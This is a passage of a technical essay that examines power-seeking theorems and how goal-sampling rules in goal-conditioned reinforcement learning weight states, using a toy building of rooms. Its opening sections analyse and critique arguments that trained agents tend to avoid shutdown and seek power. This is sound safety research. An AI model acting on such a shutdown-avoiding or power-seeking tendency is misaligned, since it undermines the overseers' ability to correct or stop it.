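Training is one source of such reasons, because it rewards some behaviours and not others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) investigates whether the tendency to avoid shutdown persists after training. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

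Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one goal, drawn uniformly at random from this set. It then enters a new state where it can shut down or do something else. From there, it can't get back to any state it visited in training. All rewards are zero or positive. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to certain other states and collect their rewards repeatedly.

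If the discount factor is high enough, shutting down is still the best choice only when its reward is larger than the reward of each of those other states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any one of them then makes shutdown the wrong choice. With n states available for the swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Suppose an agent trained elsewhere arrives in L for the first time, and entering room a shuts it down. It could stay in b or c instead, so n is 2 and the guarantee is two-thirds. With independent uniform rewards, the actual share is much higher. At γ = 0.9, a reward that repeats forever is worth ten times as much as the same reward received once, so shutdown is best only if a's reward is more than ten times each of the rewards in b and c. This happens in one draw out of 300. If a kept giving its reward like the other rooms,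 it would be best in one draw out of three. Most of the agent's tendency to avoid shutdown therefore comes from the convention that shutdown gives its reward only once.

The argument also has a gap. Krakovna and Kramar permute the rewards of unvisited states, reasoning that this leaves the rewards received in training unchanged. But suppose training always starts in L and the agent always goes to a. It never visits b, yet a compatible goal can't give b a higher reward than a, because going to a would then be a mistake. Swapping the rewards of b and d could therefore produce a goal that no longer fits the training. The argument avoids this problem if the agent could not have reached the new states from the training states.

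The assumption of a uniform draw is harder to defend. It means that training doesn't affect the agent's rewards in the new part of the environment, which is the only part where the theorem makes a prediction. Turner objects that trained networks don't generalise like this. One network learned to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. In new mazes, it tended to go to that corner and look for cheese. A goal drawn uniformly from the compatible set would almost never produce that behaviour, because most compatible goals reward arbitrary places in the new mazes.

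Krakovna answers that the set is meant to predict only the agent's tendency to seek power in a new situation, not everything it does there. An agent that had learned to care about corners and cheese might well have that tendency too. This may be right, but the fraction n/(n + 1) is no longer evidence for it, because it depends on the uniform draw.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises theorems of this kind for assuming very little about the people who design agents. An agent maximises the reward function it has, so the existence of permuted versions doesn't change its behaviour. These versions matter only if the designers or the environment could easily have given the agent one of them, and Thorstad thinks this needs an argument.

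Thorstad's 2026 paper considers a choice between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values describes someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of permutations of the values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one.

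The training-compatible goal set partly answers this objection, because it excludes goals that conflict with the agent's training. But Thorstad's example depends on a person's upbringing carrying over to people they have never met, and the uniform draw rules out that kind of carry-over. How far training carries over is an empirical question, and probably depends on how different the new situation is.

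### Randomly drawn desires

Philosophers have studied similar questions without using Markov decision processes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list of things that many agents would find useful, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the results give Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence weak support at best.

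A bias against chance can arise even when all options have the same average value. In one example, an agent can go to room a, go to room b, or toss a coin that sends it to d or e. If the value of each room is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, all three options are worth 1/2 on average. But the coin toss is best only 7/24 of the time, or about 29%, while a and b are each best about 35% of the time. Averaging two rooms makes very high values rarer, and an option usually needs a high value to beat two others.

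The biases can also conflict. In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that an action that leaves more later choices belongs to more of the agent's possible plans, which favours it, but also makes the future less predictable, which counts against it. Gallow doesn't know which effect would be stronger in a given decision.

Unreliable doors create a similar trade-off in the building. Suppose each door in L leads to the chosen room with probability p and otherwise to one of L's other two rooms at random, while R's doors always work. With uniform rewards, L's POWER is 3/8 + 3p/8, which exceeds R's 2/3 only if p is above 7/9. Below that threshold, R has higher POWER even though it has two rooms and L has three.

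Gallow's results also depend on a prior. They assume that how much an agent values one possible world gives no information about how much it values another. A critic objects that agents should value similar worlds similarly, which is the same problem as with the three cubicles. Gallow accepts that this is the assumption to challenge, but asks critics to say which probability distribution they would use instead. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* separately challenges the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

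### Power without a reward at every step

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney models an agent that moves through a finite decision tree and cares only about the final outcome, instead of assuming that it adds up a reward for each step. The agent's utilities for outcomes are random, under a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives some probability to every region of possible utilities, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. The distribution doesn't have to be uniform, and the utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

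For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The strength of the result depends on what "wider" means. If one position offers every lottery another does, plus others, a randomly selected agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the first position extends the other's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival meets the weaker condition if a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information also meets it, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

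L and R don't satisfy either condition, because no lottery available from L includes d or e. L only contains a relabelled copy of R's lotteries. For relabelled copies, Tarsney proves only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. In this building, a random agent is more likely to choose L, by three to two, if all the rooms have different utilities, but extra options don't always make a set more likely to be chosen.

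In Tarsney's counterexample, going up leads to a lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The third outcome has the same probability in all three lotteries, so an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down. Adding the lottery (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) makes going down more attractive only to agents that would have gone down without it.

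Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all decision trees by power can predict what random agents are likelier to choose. With five rooms, the proof compares two positions. In one, the agent locks a single room and then goes to one of the other four at random. In the other, it picks a favourite room, which it reaches with probability 3/7, and it ends up in each of the others with probability 1/7. Both positions treat all the rooms alike, but their expected utilities depend on how utilities are distributed:

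| Utilities of the rooms | Lock one room | Pick a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| One room is worth 0 and four are worth 1 | 1 | 6/7 |
| One room is worth 1 and four are worth 0 | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| Independent and uniform from 0 to 1 | 7/12 | 25/42 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad room, so it prefers to lock a room. An agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of reaching the one good room. With uniform utilities, the two positions are nearly equal, at about 0.58 and 0.60. Permuting the rooms doesn't resolve the difference between the agents, because it changes which of the five rooms is bad but not how many are. Even if all outcomes deserve equal treatment, we still need to know whether good outcomes are common or rare.

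This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power under any utility function. Tarsney therefore expects power to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power than that of agents with many competitors. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems would be close to random.

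### When an agent would pursue power

Tarsney's theorems describe what random agents would choose, so they are closer to claims about behaviour than findings of high average value are. Before drawing conclusions about danger, Thorstad also requires an argument that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that likes having options may still not want to go that far to get them.

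In the building, a penalty for passing through L can make R the better hub to enter on average, even though L still gives the agent more to choose from. At γ = 0.9 and with uniform rewards, L's average optimal value was 7.25 and R's was 6.5. Suppose that passing through L harms a bystander, and that the agent counts this as a loss of 1. L's average optimal value then falls to 6.25, below R's. POWER leaves out the reward of the starting state, so it remains 3/4 for L and 2/3 for R.

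## When an agent's values average over goals at all

POWER is an average that an outside observer calculates. A goal-conditioned agent doesn't need this average, because it learns a separate value V(s, g) for each goal g. That value depends on the environment, the reward for reaching g, and the policy the agent follows when g is its goal, but not on how often training draws g. Modirshanechi and colleagues point this out in an appendix on uneven goal distributions, so their comparison of different definitions of "reaching" a goal holds for any such distribution. In the building, V(R, d) is 1 and V(L, d) is 0 whether d is the goal in 1% of episodes or in 99%.

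The best policy doesn't depend on the sampling rate either. Write p(g) for the probability of goal g and π_g for the policy the agent uses when its goal is g. Then

$$\max_{\{\pi_g\}} \sum_g p(g)\,V^{\pi_g}(s,g) \;=\; \sum_g p(g)\,\max_{\pi_g} V^{\pi_g}(s,g)$$

Each term has its own policy, so the agent can improve one term without changing the others. Multiplying a term by its goal's probability, whether 0.01 or 0.99, doesn't change which policy maximizes it. Only a probability of zero makes a difference, because that goal then drops out of the sum.

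This assumes exact learning and enough coverage. An agent that stores its values in a table, with one entry for each state and goal, takes longer to fill in the entries for a rare goal but ends up with the same values as if the goal were common, provided it tries the relevant actions often enough to find out where they lead.

So the prior can matter only where something combines the goals. A test score combines them after training, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe average test performance as the main thing the goal distribution affects. If the test probabilities change from 0.2 for every room to 0.1 for a, b and c and 0.35 for d and e, L's score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though no entry in the agent's table has changed.

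### Averaging before or after choosing a policy

There are two natural ways to combine reward functions, and they differ in what the agent knows when it acts. The average optimal value, V̄(s), assumes that the agent knows its reward function before it picks a policy. If it doesn't, it has to commit to one policy for all of them, and the most it can expect is

$$B(s) \;=\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_r\left[V^\pi_r(s)\right] \;=\; \max_\pi V^\pi_{\bar r}(s)$$

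where r̄ is the mean reward function, which gives each state its average reward under the prior. The second equality holds because a policy's value is the discounted time it spends in each state multiplied by that state's reward. The time doesn't depend on the reward function, so averaging the values is the same as averaging the rewards first. B(s) is therefore the best return on the average reward.

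B(s) is never larger than the average optimal value. For any policy π and any reward function r, the value of π is at most the value of the best policy for r. Averaging both sides over r gives

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[V^\pi_r(s)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_r(s)\right] \;=\; \bar{V}(s)$$

This holds for every π, including the one that achieves B(s). The two sides are equal when a single policy is optimal for almost every reward function in the prior. The gap between them is the value of knowing the reward function in advance.

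*Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (Dimitrakakis, 2011) states the same bound for an agent that is unsure about its whole environment, not just the reward. In that case, the shortcut of using the mean no longer works. Suppose the door to room a either always opens or never does, with equal probability, and the agent may keep trying it. In the average environment the door opens on half of all tries, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get in, but its actual chance of getting in is one half. Dimitrakakis warns that the best policy for the average environment can be much worse than the best policy under the agent's actual uncertainty. The formula for B(s) works only because the building is the same for every reward function here.

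### When the agent finds out its goal

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the five rooms, so the mean reward is 1/5 in every room. An agent that never finds out which room is the goal succeeds 1/5 of the time wherever it goes, so L and R tie. If it finds out in the hub, after its first move, L and R keep their earlier values of 3/5 and 2/5.

| When the agent finds out its goal | Value of F | Value of L | Value of R |
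|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 1 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| On arriving in a hub | 3/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Never | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The agent at the fork should prefer L as such only in the middle row. If it knows its goal at the fork, it goes to the hub that leads to that goal. If it will never know its goal, the extra door is no use to it.

Modirshanechi and colleagues generalize the tie. They split an agent's average performance into what it would get by pursuing a randomly chosen goal and its goal sensitivity, which is the improvement from pursuing the right one. With N equally likely goal states, the first part is exactly 1/N from every starting state under two of their three definitions of reaching a goal. If all eight states of the building are possible goals, L's score of 3/8 is 1/8 plus a goal sensitivity of 2/8, and R's score of 2/8 is 1/8 plus 1/8, so L's lead comes entirely from goal sensitivity.

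Any IID prior produces the same tie as uniform rewards did when the agent had to choose its room without knowing the rewards. The mean reward is equal in every state, so the ranking by POWER disappears.

With unequal probabilities, an uninformed agent does prefer some states, but for their mean reward rather than the options they offer. If a, b and c have probability 0.1 each and d and e have 0.35 each, the agent heads for d or e and succeeds 35% of the time, so R is worth 0.35 to it and L is worth 0.1. Blocking the door to e leaves R's value at 0.35 for the uninformed agent, which can still go to d, but lowers it from 0.7 to 0.35 for an agent that finds out its goal in the hub.

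The informed agent values a hub at the sum of the probabilities of the goals reachable from it, while the uninformed agent values it at the largest of them. The two agents can therefore rank the hubs in opposite orders. With probabilities of 0.2 each for a, b and c, 0.4 for d and zero for e, L is worth 0.6 and R is worth 0.4 if the agent will find out its goal. If it won't, L is worth only 0.2 and R is still worth 0.4.

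### Finding out along the way

An agent can also learn about the reward through its own actions, which puts it somewhere between the two formulas. Suppose the five rooms are again equally likely to be the goal, and a note naming the goal hangs in R but not in L. R is then worth 2/5, because the agent can read the note and pick the right door if the goal is d or e. L is worth only 1/5, even though it has more doors, because the agent has to guess which one to take.

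To plan for this, the agent has to anticipate how its beliefs will change. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the standard method, which includes the agent's belief about the reward in the state. "In R, having read that the goal is d" then becomes a different state from "in R, not knowing the goal". There are usually far too many combinations of states and beliefs for exact planning. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a common shortcut that solves the average environment while holding the belief fixed during planning. An agent that plans this way at the fork would rate both hubs at 1/5, because its plan doesn't account for reading the note.

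Ollivier points out that zero-shot reinforcement learning assumes the agent receives a full description of the reward before it acts. When the agent lacks that description, Ollivier thinks meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt to a new task from experience, is probably the better approach.

### Reward functions that share a task vector

A zero-shot agent may know its reward function only in part, because it sees only the short list of numbers that describes the task. Call this list the task vector, z. The agent follows one policy, π_z, for all the reward functions that share it. Ollivier's Proposition 2 gives the best policy in this situation. Group the reward functions by their task vectors and average within each group first:

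$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[V^{\pi_{z(r)}}_r(s)\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_{r \mid z}\left[V^{\pi_z}_r(s)\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\left[V^{\pi_z}_{r_z}(s)\right]$$

Here r_z is the prior-weighted mean of all the reward functions that share z. The last step follows as before, because these reward functions share one policy, and that policy's average value across them equals its value on their average reward. Each task vector has its own policy, so the agent can optimise the policies separately, and the best π_z is the optimal policy for r_z.

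The score from a state is the average optimal value if every reward function has its own task vector, and the best return on the average reward if they all share one. Between these extremes, the score depends on which reward functions share a vector. Suppose the five rooms are equally likely goals and there are two task vectors, one for a, b and c and one for d and e. An agent in L that receives the first vector knows only that its goal is behind L, so it succeeds one time in three. L scores 3/5 × 1/3 and R scores 2/5 × 1/2, so both hubs score 1/5. With three task vectors, one for a and d, one for b and e, and one for c alone, L scores 3/5 and R scores 2/5. An agent in L that receives the vector for a and d can reach a but not d, so not knowing which is the goal doesn't lower its score.

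The mathematics of averaging over goals predates zero-shot training. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot that will get no more information about what a person wants should maximise the mean reward under its current belief. It credits the underlying result to Ramachandran and Amir (2007). *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same result. It trains a network on examples of behaviour to predict each state's reward. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the mean, so an agent that maximises the predicted reward does as well as the observed behaviour allows.

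An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how much a little information can be worth. A robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The person it works for values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If the robot knows nothing more, it should act as if θ were 1/2 and make 50 of each, for a reward of 50. Making 50 of each is the best choice for only a ninth of the possible values of θ. A robot that knew θ would get an average reward of about 67.8.

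In the example, the person first makes two items while the robot watches. The person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. After seeing two staples, the robot should act as if θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75. Averaged over all values of θ, the robot's reward is now about 66.7. Observing one action with three possible outcomes closes most of the gap, much as three well-chosen task vectors would.

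Ollivier notes that uncertainty about the reward doesn't make the best policy more cautious or more random. Every policy π_z is optimal for some reward function r_z, and if the agent can reach the best state for r_z and stay there, it does. Choosing a room at random may be as good as going to a fixed one, but never better.

This changes if the objective also penalises variation in the expected return across reward functions, which Ollivier considers as a possible extension. From L, the agent that never finds out which of the five rooms is its goal can pick each room a third of the time, which gives it an expected return of 1/3 if the goal is behind L and 0 if it isn't. From R it can get 1/2 or 0. The mean is 1/5 in both cases, but the variance is about 0.027 for L and 0.06 for R, so any penalty on variance makes L the better choice. Under such an objective, extra doors can be useful to an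 agent even if it never learns anything about its goal.

### Training an agent to prefer options

Without a penalty of that kind, options are worth having because the agent may find out later which one it needs. Training on many goals doesn't by itself give the agent this reason to go to L, which has more doors. A goal-conditioned agent sent to d goes to R, however many of its other training goals were behind L. If the programmer leaves the goal out of the agent's inputs, the agent learns the policy for the mean reward, which doesn't depend on the number of doors.

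Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, supply the missing reason deliberately. They want an agent to finish its task without doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase that someone may want to put flowers in later. They therefore give the agent an extra reward for how well it could do on a future task, drawn uniformly from all possible goal states, starting from wherever the current task leaves it:

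$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) \;=\; \beta \sum_i \frac{1}{N}\,V^*_i(s)$$

The agent gets this reward when it finishes the current task, and the same quantity multiplied by 1 − γ during the task. N is the number of states, β sets how much the future matters, and V*_i(s) is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach goal i. The sum is an average of the best returns across goals, and the agent now maximises it as part of its reward.

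Suppose the current task is to leave the fork, and it ends when the agent reaches either hub. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, ending in L earns (1 + 3 × 0.9)/8, or about 0.46, because the future goal could be L itself or any of its three rooms. Ending in R earns 0.35, so the agent goes to L even though the current task can be completed equally well at either hub.

The extra reward can also encourage interference. If a person is eating, future tasks involving the food are about to become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this, at least in environments without randomness, by comparing the agent with one that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future goal only if the default agent could reach it too, and the credit comes no sooner than the default agent would reach the goal. If the default leads to R,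 the extra reward now favours R, even with the same prior over future goals. Ending in L earns nothing because no goal is reachable from both hubs, while ending in R still earns 0.35.

For an agent without a reward of this kind, the prior over training goals can have an effect only when the agent doesn't learn each goal exactly and separately. A network with limited capacity may fit common goals well and rare ones poorly. The goals an agent pursues also affect which states it visits and so what data it collects. If d is never a training goal, the agent may never open that door. Goals that share a task vector also share a policy, and the prior determines which of them that policy serves. If a and d share a task vector, and d was the likelier goal in training, an agent at the fork goes to d even when the user has asked for a.

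## How goal sampling weights the states an agent is trained to reach

In goal-conditioned training, the prior comes from the rule that picks a goal for each training example. Each example combines a state with a goal. If p(g | s) is the probability that the rule picks goal g for an example in state s, the average value of s over its training examples is

$$A(s) \;=\; \sum_g p(g \mid s)\,V(s,g)$$

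If the rule ignores the state, all states face the same goals, and for a perfect agent A(s) is the average optimal value under a single prior. Many common rules don't ignore it. A(L) and A(R) then average over different goals, so a higher average no longer means that a state is useful for more goals. (Unless stated otherwise, the figures below assume a perfect agent and count only success, not how soon it comes.)

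### Uniform goals and goals from the data

When each room has probability 1/5, L scores 0.6 and R scores 0.4. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of average, called coverage, as its test score. Coverage measures how often the agent succeeds across all the goals.

Uniform sampling is harder in training, because the programmer has to know which goals are possible. In one experiment, a point can move only within a thin strip of a space with several dimensions. In six dimensions, the strip fills about 0.02% of the space, so almost every uniformly drawn goal is impossible and the agent learns nothing from trying it. The problem is worse with images, because a uniform draw over pixel values is unlikely to produce a picture of anything real, as *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) notes.

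Goals drawn uniformly at the start of each episode can also become unevenly distributed across the states the agent visits. Suppose every episode starts at the fork with a uniformly drawn room as its goal. At first the agent picks a hub at random, so examples from L include all five goals and A(L) is 0.6. Once the agent is competent, it enters L only when its goal is a, b or c. Its new examples from L then contain only goals reachable from L, and the same is true of R, so both hubs score 1. To keep the scores at 0.6 and 0.4, the programmer has to start some episodes in the hubs or draw a fresh goal for each stored example.

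A common alternative is to draw goals from states the agent has already visited. Suppose the data come from an agent that turned right at the fork 70% of the time and then picked a door at random. Rooms a, b and c each make up 0.1 of the final states, and d and e each make up 0.35. If goals are drawn at random from these final states, L scores 0.3 and R scores 0.7. The earlier example permuted these same probabilities across the rooms, and L had the higher POWER in nine of the ten resulting priors. This dataset produces the tenth, in which R has the higher POWER.

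Under this rule, a hub's score is the share of past visits that ended behind it. A fourth door in L would add nothing to L's score if the agent had never opened it. Time spent in a room can also affect the score. If the agent visits all five rooms equally often but stays ten steps in d and one step in each of the others, d accounts for ten of every fourteen stored room states. A rule that draws from all of these states gives R a score of 11/14, or about 0.79, even though the agent had no preference for R's rooms when it chose a door.

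### Hindsight relabelling

Agents that get a reward only at the goal have trouble starting to learn, because they may never reach it by chance. *Hindsight Experience Replay* illustrates this with a task in which the agent flips one bit per step to make a row of bits match a random target. The DQN algorithm solves the task only with 13 bits or fewer. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible states, so exploring more widely hardly helps.

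Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn from failed episodes. After an episode, the algorithm stores the trajectory again as if a state the agent later reached had been the goal. A sequence of flips that missed the target is still an example of how to reach the pattern it ended on. With relabelling, DQN solves the bit-flipping task with up to 50 bits. The method requires a learning algorithm that can learn from actions the agent took while pursuing a different goal.

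The paper compares four rules for choosing the new goals. Each rule uses either the final state of the episode, a random later state, a random state from anywhere in the episode, or a random state from all of training so far. A simulated robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box. With every rule except the last, the arm learned to push and pick up almost perfectly. It learned to slide almost perfectly only with the rule that uses later states, which worked best with four or eight new goals for each original one.

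In the building, an agent in L that went on to room a gets a as its new goal, and an agent in R that went on to d gets d. Both succeed by construction, so both hubs score 1. Room a also scores 1, even though an agent there can only stay. Each state's score counts only goals that the agent went on to reach from it, so the number of other goals it could have reached has no effect.

Drawing goals from anywhere in the episode doesn't give the hubs different scores either. In an episode that goes from F to L to a, with one stored example of each state, the possible goals for L are F, L and a. L can reach two of these three, and R can reach two of the three in its own episodes, so both score 2/3. Of the four rules, only drawing from all of training can give the hubs different scores, and it was the worst for learning in these experiments.

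The algorithm also keeps each original goal. If it adds four later states as goals for every original goal, and the agent still picks its hub at random, L scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 and R scores 0.88, so relabelling shrinks L's lead from 0.2 to 0.04.

### A mixture from 2026

Recent methods often combine several sampling rules. In *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Choi, Lee and Seo (2026) train an agent only on a fixed dataset. When they train its value function, the goal is the current state with probability 0.2, a later state of the same trajectory with probability 0.5, and a random state from the whole dataset with probability 0.3. Among the later states, nearer ones are more likely to be chosen. Choi and colleagues say this mixture balances learning about immediate rewards, learning about distant rewards and covering many states.

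An agent whose goal is its current state has already succeeded, and in the building a later state of its trajectory is always reachable. That guarantees every state a score of 0.7. Only the random goals can separate the hubs. If they are uniform over the five rooms, then

$$A(L) = 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88, \qquad A(R) = 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$$

The actual rule samples goals at random from the data, so the goals are spread evenly across the rooms only if the data are. With data from the agent that usually turned right, R ranks higher.

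| How the rule picks goals | L | R | Room a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the rooms | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Final rooms in the data | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| A later state of the same trajectory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixture, random goals uniform over the rooms | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Mixture, random goals from the data | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

These are averages over training examples, and the value for each fixed goal is the same in every row. Under the mixture, a plot of each state's average learned value during training would show L and R almost level, with a dead-end room not far behind. But if the trained network's values were averaged over all five rooms as goals, with each room counted once, L would score 0.6 and R 0.4. The near-tie comes from the choice of training examples, not from what the network has learned about the doors.

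This requires training the network on examples of failure. If the training goals are all later states of the same trajectory, L is never paired with d, and the network can predict success for that pair because every training example ended in success. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* describes this bias towards successful examples as a weakness of relabelling. The random goals in the mixture correct the bias because the agent can't reach many of them.

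When training the policy, Choi and colleagues instead draw the final goal uniformly from the same trajectory, so random goals from elsewhere in the dataset affect the policy only through the value function. Their agent, which plans a chain of intermediate goals, reached its goal 78% of the time in a giant maze, against 65% for an earlier hierarchical method. It arranged three cubes successfully 42% of the time, against 17% for the best of the eight other methods. The main comparisons vary the network's design and the number of intermediate goals, so they don't test whether 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 are good choices.

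### When relabelling changes the values themselves

Relabelling doesn't change the value of each fixed goal in the building because the building has no randomness. Schroecker and Isbell show that relabelling can distort these values when actions have uncertain results. In their example, an agent has to walk around a cliff, and noise sometimes pushes it sideways. Whenever it falls, relabelling replaces the true goal with the place where the agent ended up. The agent then learns about the true goal only from the walks that succeeded, so it underestimates the danger and takes a short path too close to the edge.

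The error comes from choosing the goal after seeing what happened. If s′ is the next state and the rule picks g from what followed, the examples follow the distribution

$$p(s' \mid s,a)\;p(g \mid s,a,s') \;=\; p(g \mid s,a)\;p(s' \mid s,a,g)$$

On the right, the next state depends on the goal, so the agent learns as if actions were more likely to lead to whatever goal it has been given.

Training only on relabelled examples can reverse the ranking of the hubs. Suppose every door in L leads to a, b or c at random, so an agent in L reaches the one it is aiming for only a third of the time, while R's doors work normally. With uniform goals, L is worth 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and R is worth 0.4. But in the relabelled data, every example from L with goal a ended in a, and the same holds for b and c. An agent trained only on this data learns a value of 1 for each of L's rooms, so it rates L at 0.6, above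 R.

The random goals in the 2026 mixture reduce the error but don't remove it. If they are uniform over the rooms and the network learns the average outcome for each combination, it estimates the chance of reaching a from L at about 0.82 instead of 0.33. L's estimated value, averaged over the five goals, is then 0.49, which is still higher than R's.

Schroecker and Isbell avoid the bias by using later states to estimate how likely each goal is to follow a given state and action. They count all tries, not only those with the right label. In L, a third of all tries end in a, so the estimate is 1/3. They then use the larger of this estimate and an ordinary learned value, because in practice both tend to be too low.

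### Curricula based on difficulty

Another drawback of drawing goals from past data is that the agent keeps practising what it has already done. From 2017 onwards, several groups developed curricula, which change the goal distribution as the agent learns. Many of these look for goals of intermediate difficulty. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that short-term progress on such goals should lead to better long-term performance. It also describes finding them by training several value functions and looking for goals on which they disagree. The value functions agree about goals that are too easy or too hard, because the agent always succeeds or always fails at them.

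Goal GAN, a method by Florensa and colleagues, measures a goal's difficulty directly, by how often the current agent reaches it. It keeps the goals that the agent reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. One network learns to recognise such goals while another learns to generate more of them. Two-thirds of the training goals come from the generator, and the other third comes from a store of earlier goals so that the agent doesn't forget how to reach them.

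The goal generator was tested on a simulated four-legged robot and on a point moving through a maze with several paths. In the point maze, coverage rose from 0.014 after the first round of training to 0.53 after ten rounds and 0.98 after a hundred. Uniform sampling did very badly with the four-legged robot because most of the goals it attempted were impossible or far beyond its current ability. Only about 20% of the goals the generator produced in the robot's maze were in the intended range, though.

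Suppose an agent in the building always reaches a, b and c from the fork, reaches d half the time and never reaches e, so only d is in the intended range. If the generator works perfectly and the store holds a, b and c, d gets probability 2/3 and a, b and c share the other 1/3. L then scores 1/3 and R scores 2/3. Earlier, while the agent was still learning to reach a, L would have scored higher. The average depends on what the agent is currently learning, so a high score for R may mean only that R's rooms are the ones the agent hasn't mastered yet.

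### Curricula based on rarity

Pong and colleagues wanted to sample goals uniformly from the valid states without knowing in advance which states are valid. Their method, Skew-Fit, fits a model q to the states the agent has visited and draws new goals from those states, weighting each by q(s)^α. The exponent α is between −1 and 0, and negative values give rarely visited states more weight. With α = 0, goals are drawn in proportion to how often each state was visited. With α = −1 and an exact model, the weights cancel the visit frequencies, so goals are uniform over the visited states.

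For the agent that usually turned right, L scores 0.3 at α = 0 and 0.6 at α = −1. At α = −0.5, each room's probability is proportional to the square root of its frequency, and L scores about 0.44. L overtakes R once α is below about −0.68. With milder weighting, L also overtakes R, but over several rounds. If the agent always reaches its assigned goal, a second round at α = −0.5 raises L's score to 0.52, and later rounds bring it closer to 0.6. Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to the uniform distribution if the model and the agent are well behaved, for example if states that the model rates as common tend to actually be common.

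In a simple test with four connected rooms, an agent that drew its goals from past experience mostly set goals near its starting point. Skew-Fit spread them almost evenly over all four rooms. In a harder test, where a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a labyrinth, Skew-Fit was the only method compared that made much progress. Skew-Fit also trained a real robot arm to open a door from camera images, with no reward for opening it. The arm opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half, with a final success rate of 95%. Without the extra weight on rare states, the same learning method only began to open the door after five hours. In similar experiments in simulation, the goal images always showed the door closed when this weighting was removed, which may explain the delay.

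Skew-Fit's goals still depend on what counts as a state. When the three cubicles replace room d, Skew-Fit spreads its goals evenly over seven places, four of them behind R, so R scores 4/7. When states are camera images, a room that can look many different ways will get more goals than a room that always looks much the same.

*Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces MEGA, a method that targets the rarest goals more directly. It picks goals that the agent has reached before but that lie in sparsely visited areas, and the agent explores from there. On long tasks such as navigating mazes and stacking blocks, it needed about a tenth as much experience as earlier methods. In the building, rooms a, b and c are the rarest, so a rule that always picks the rarest room would choose only among these, which gives L a score of 1 and R a score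 of 0. These scores hold until the agent has visited a, b and c as often as d and e.

The same dataset can therefore give L a score of 0.3, 0.6 or 1, depending on whether the rule follows the visit frequencies, cancels them or picks the rarest room.

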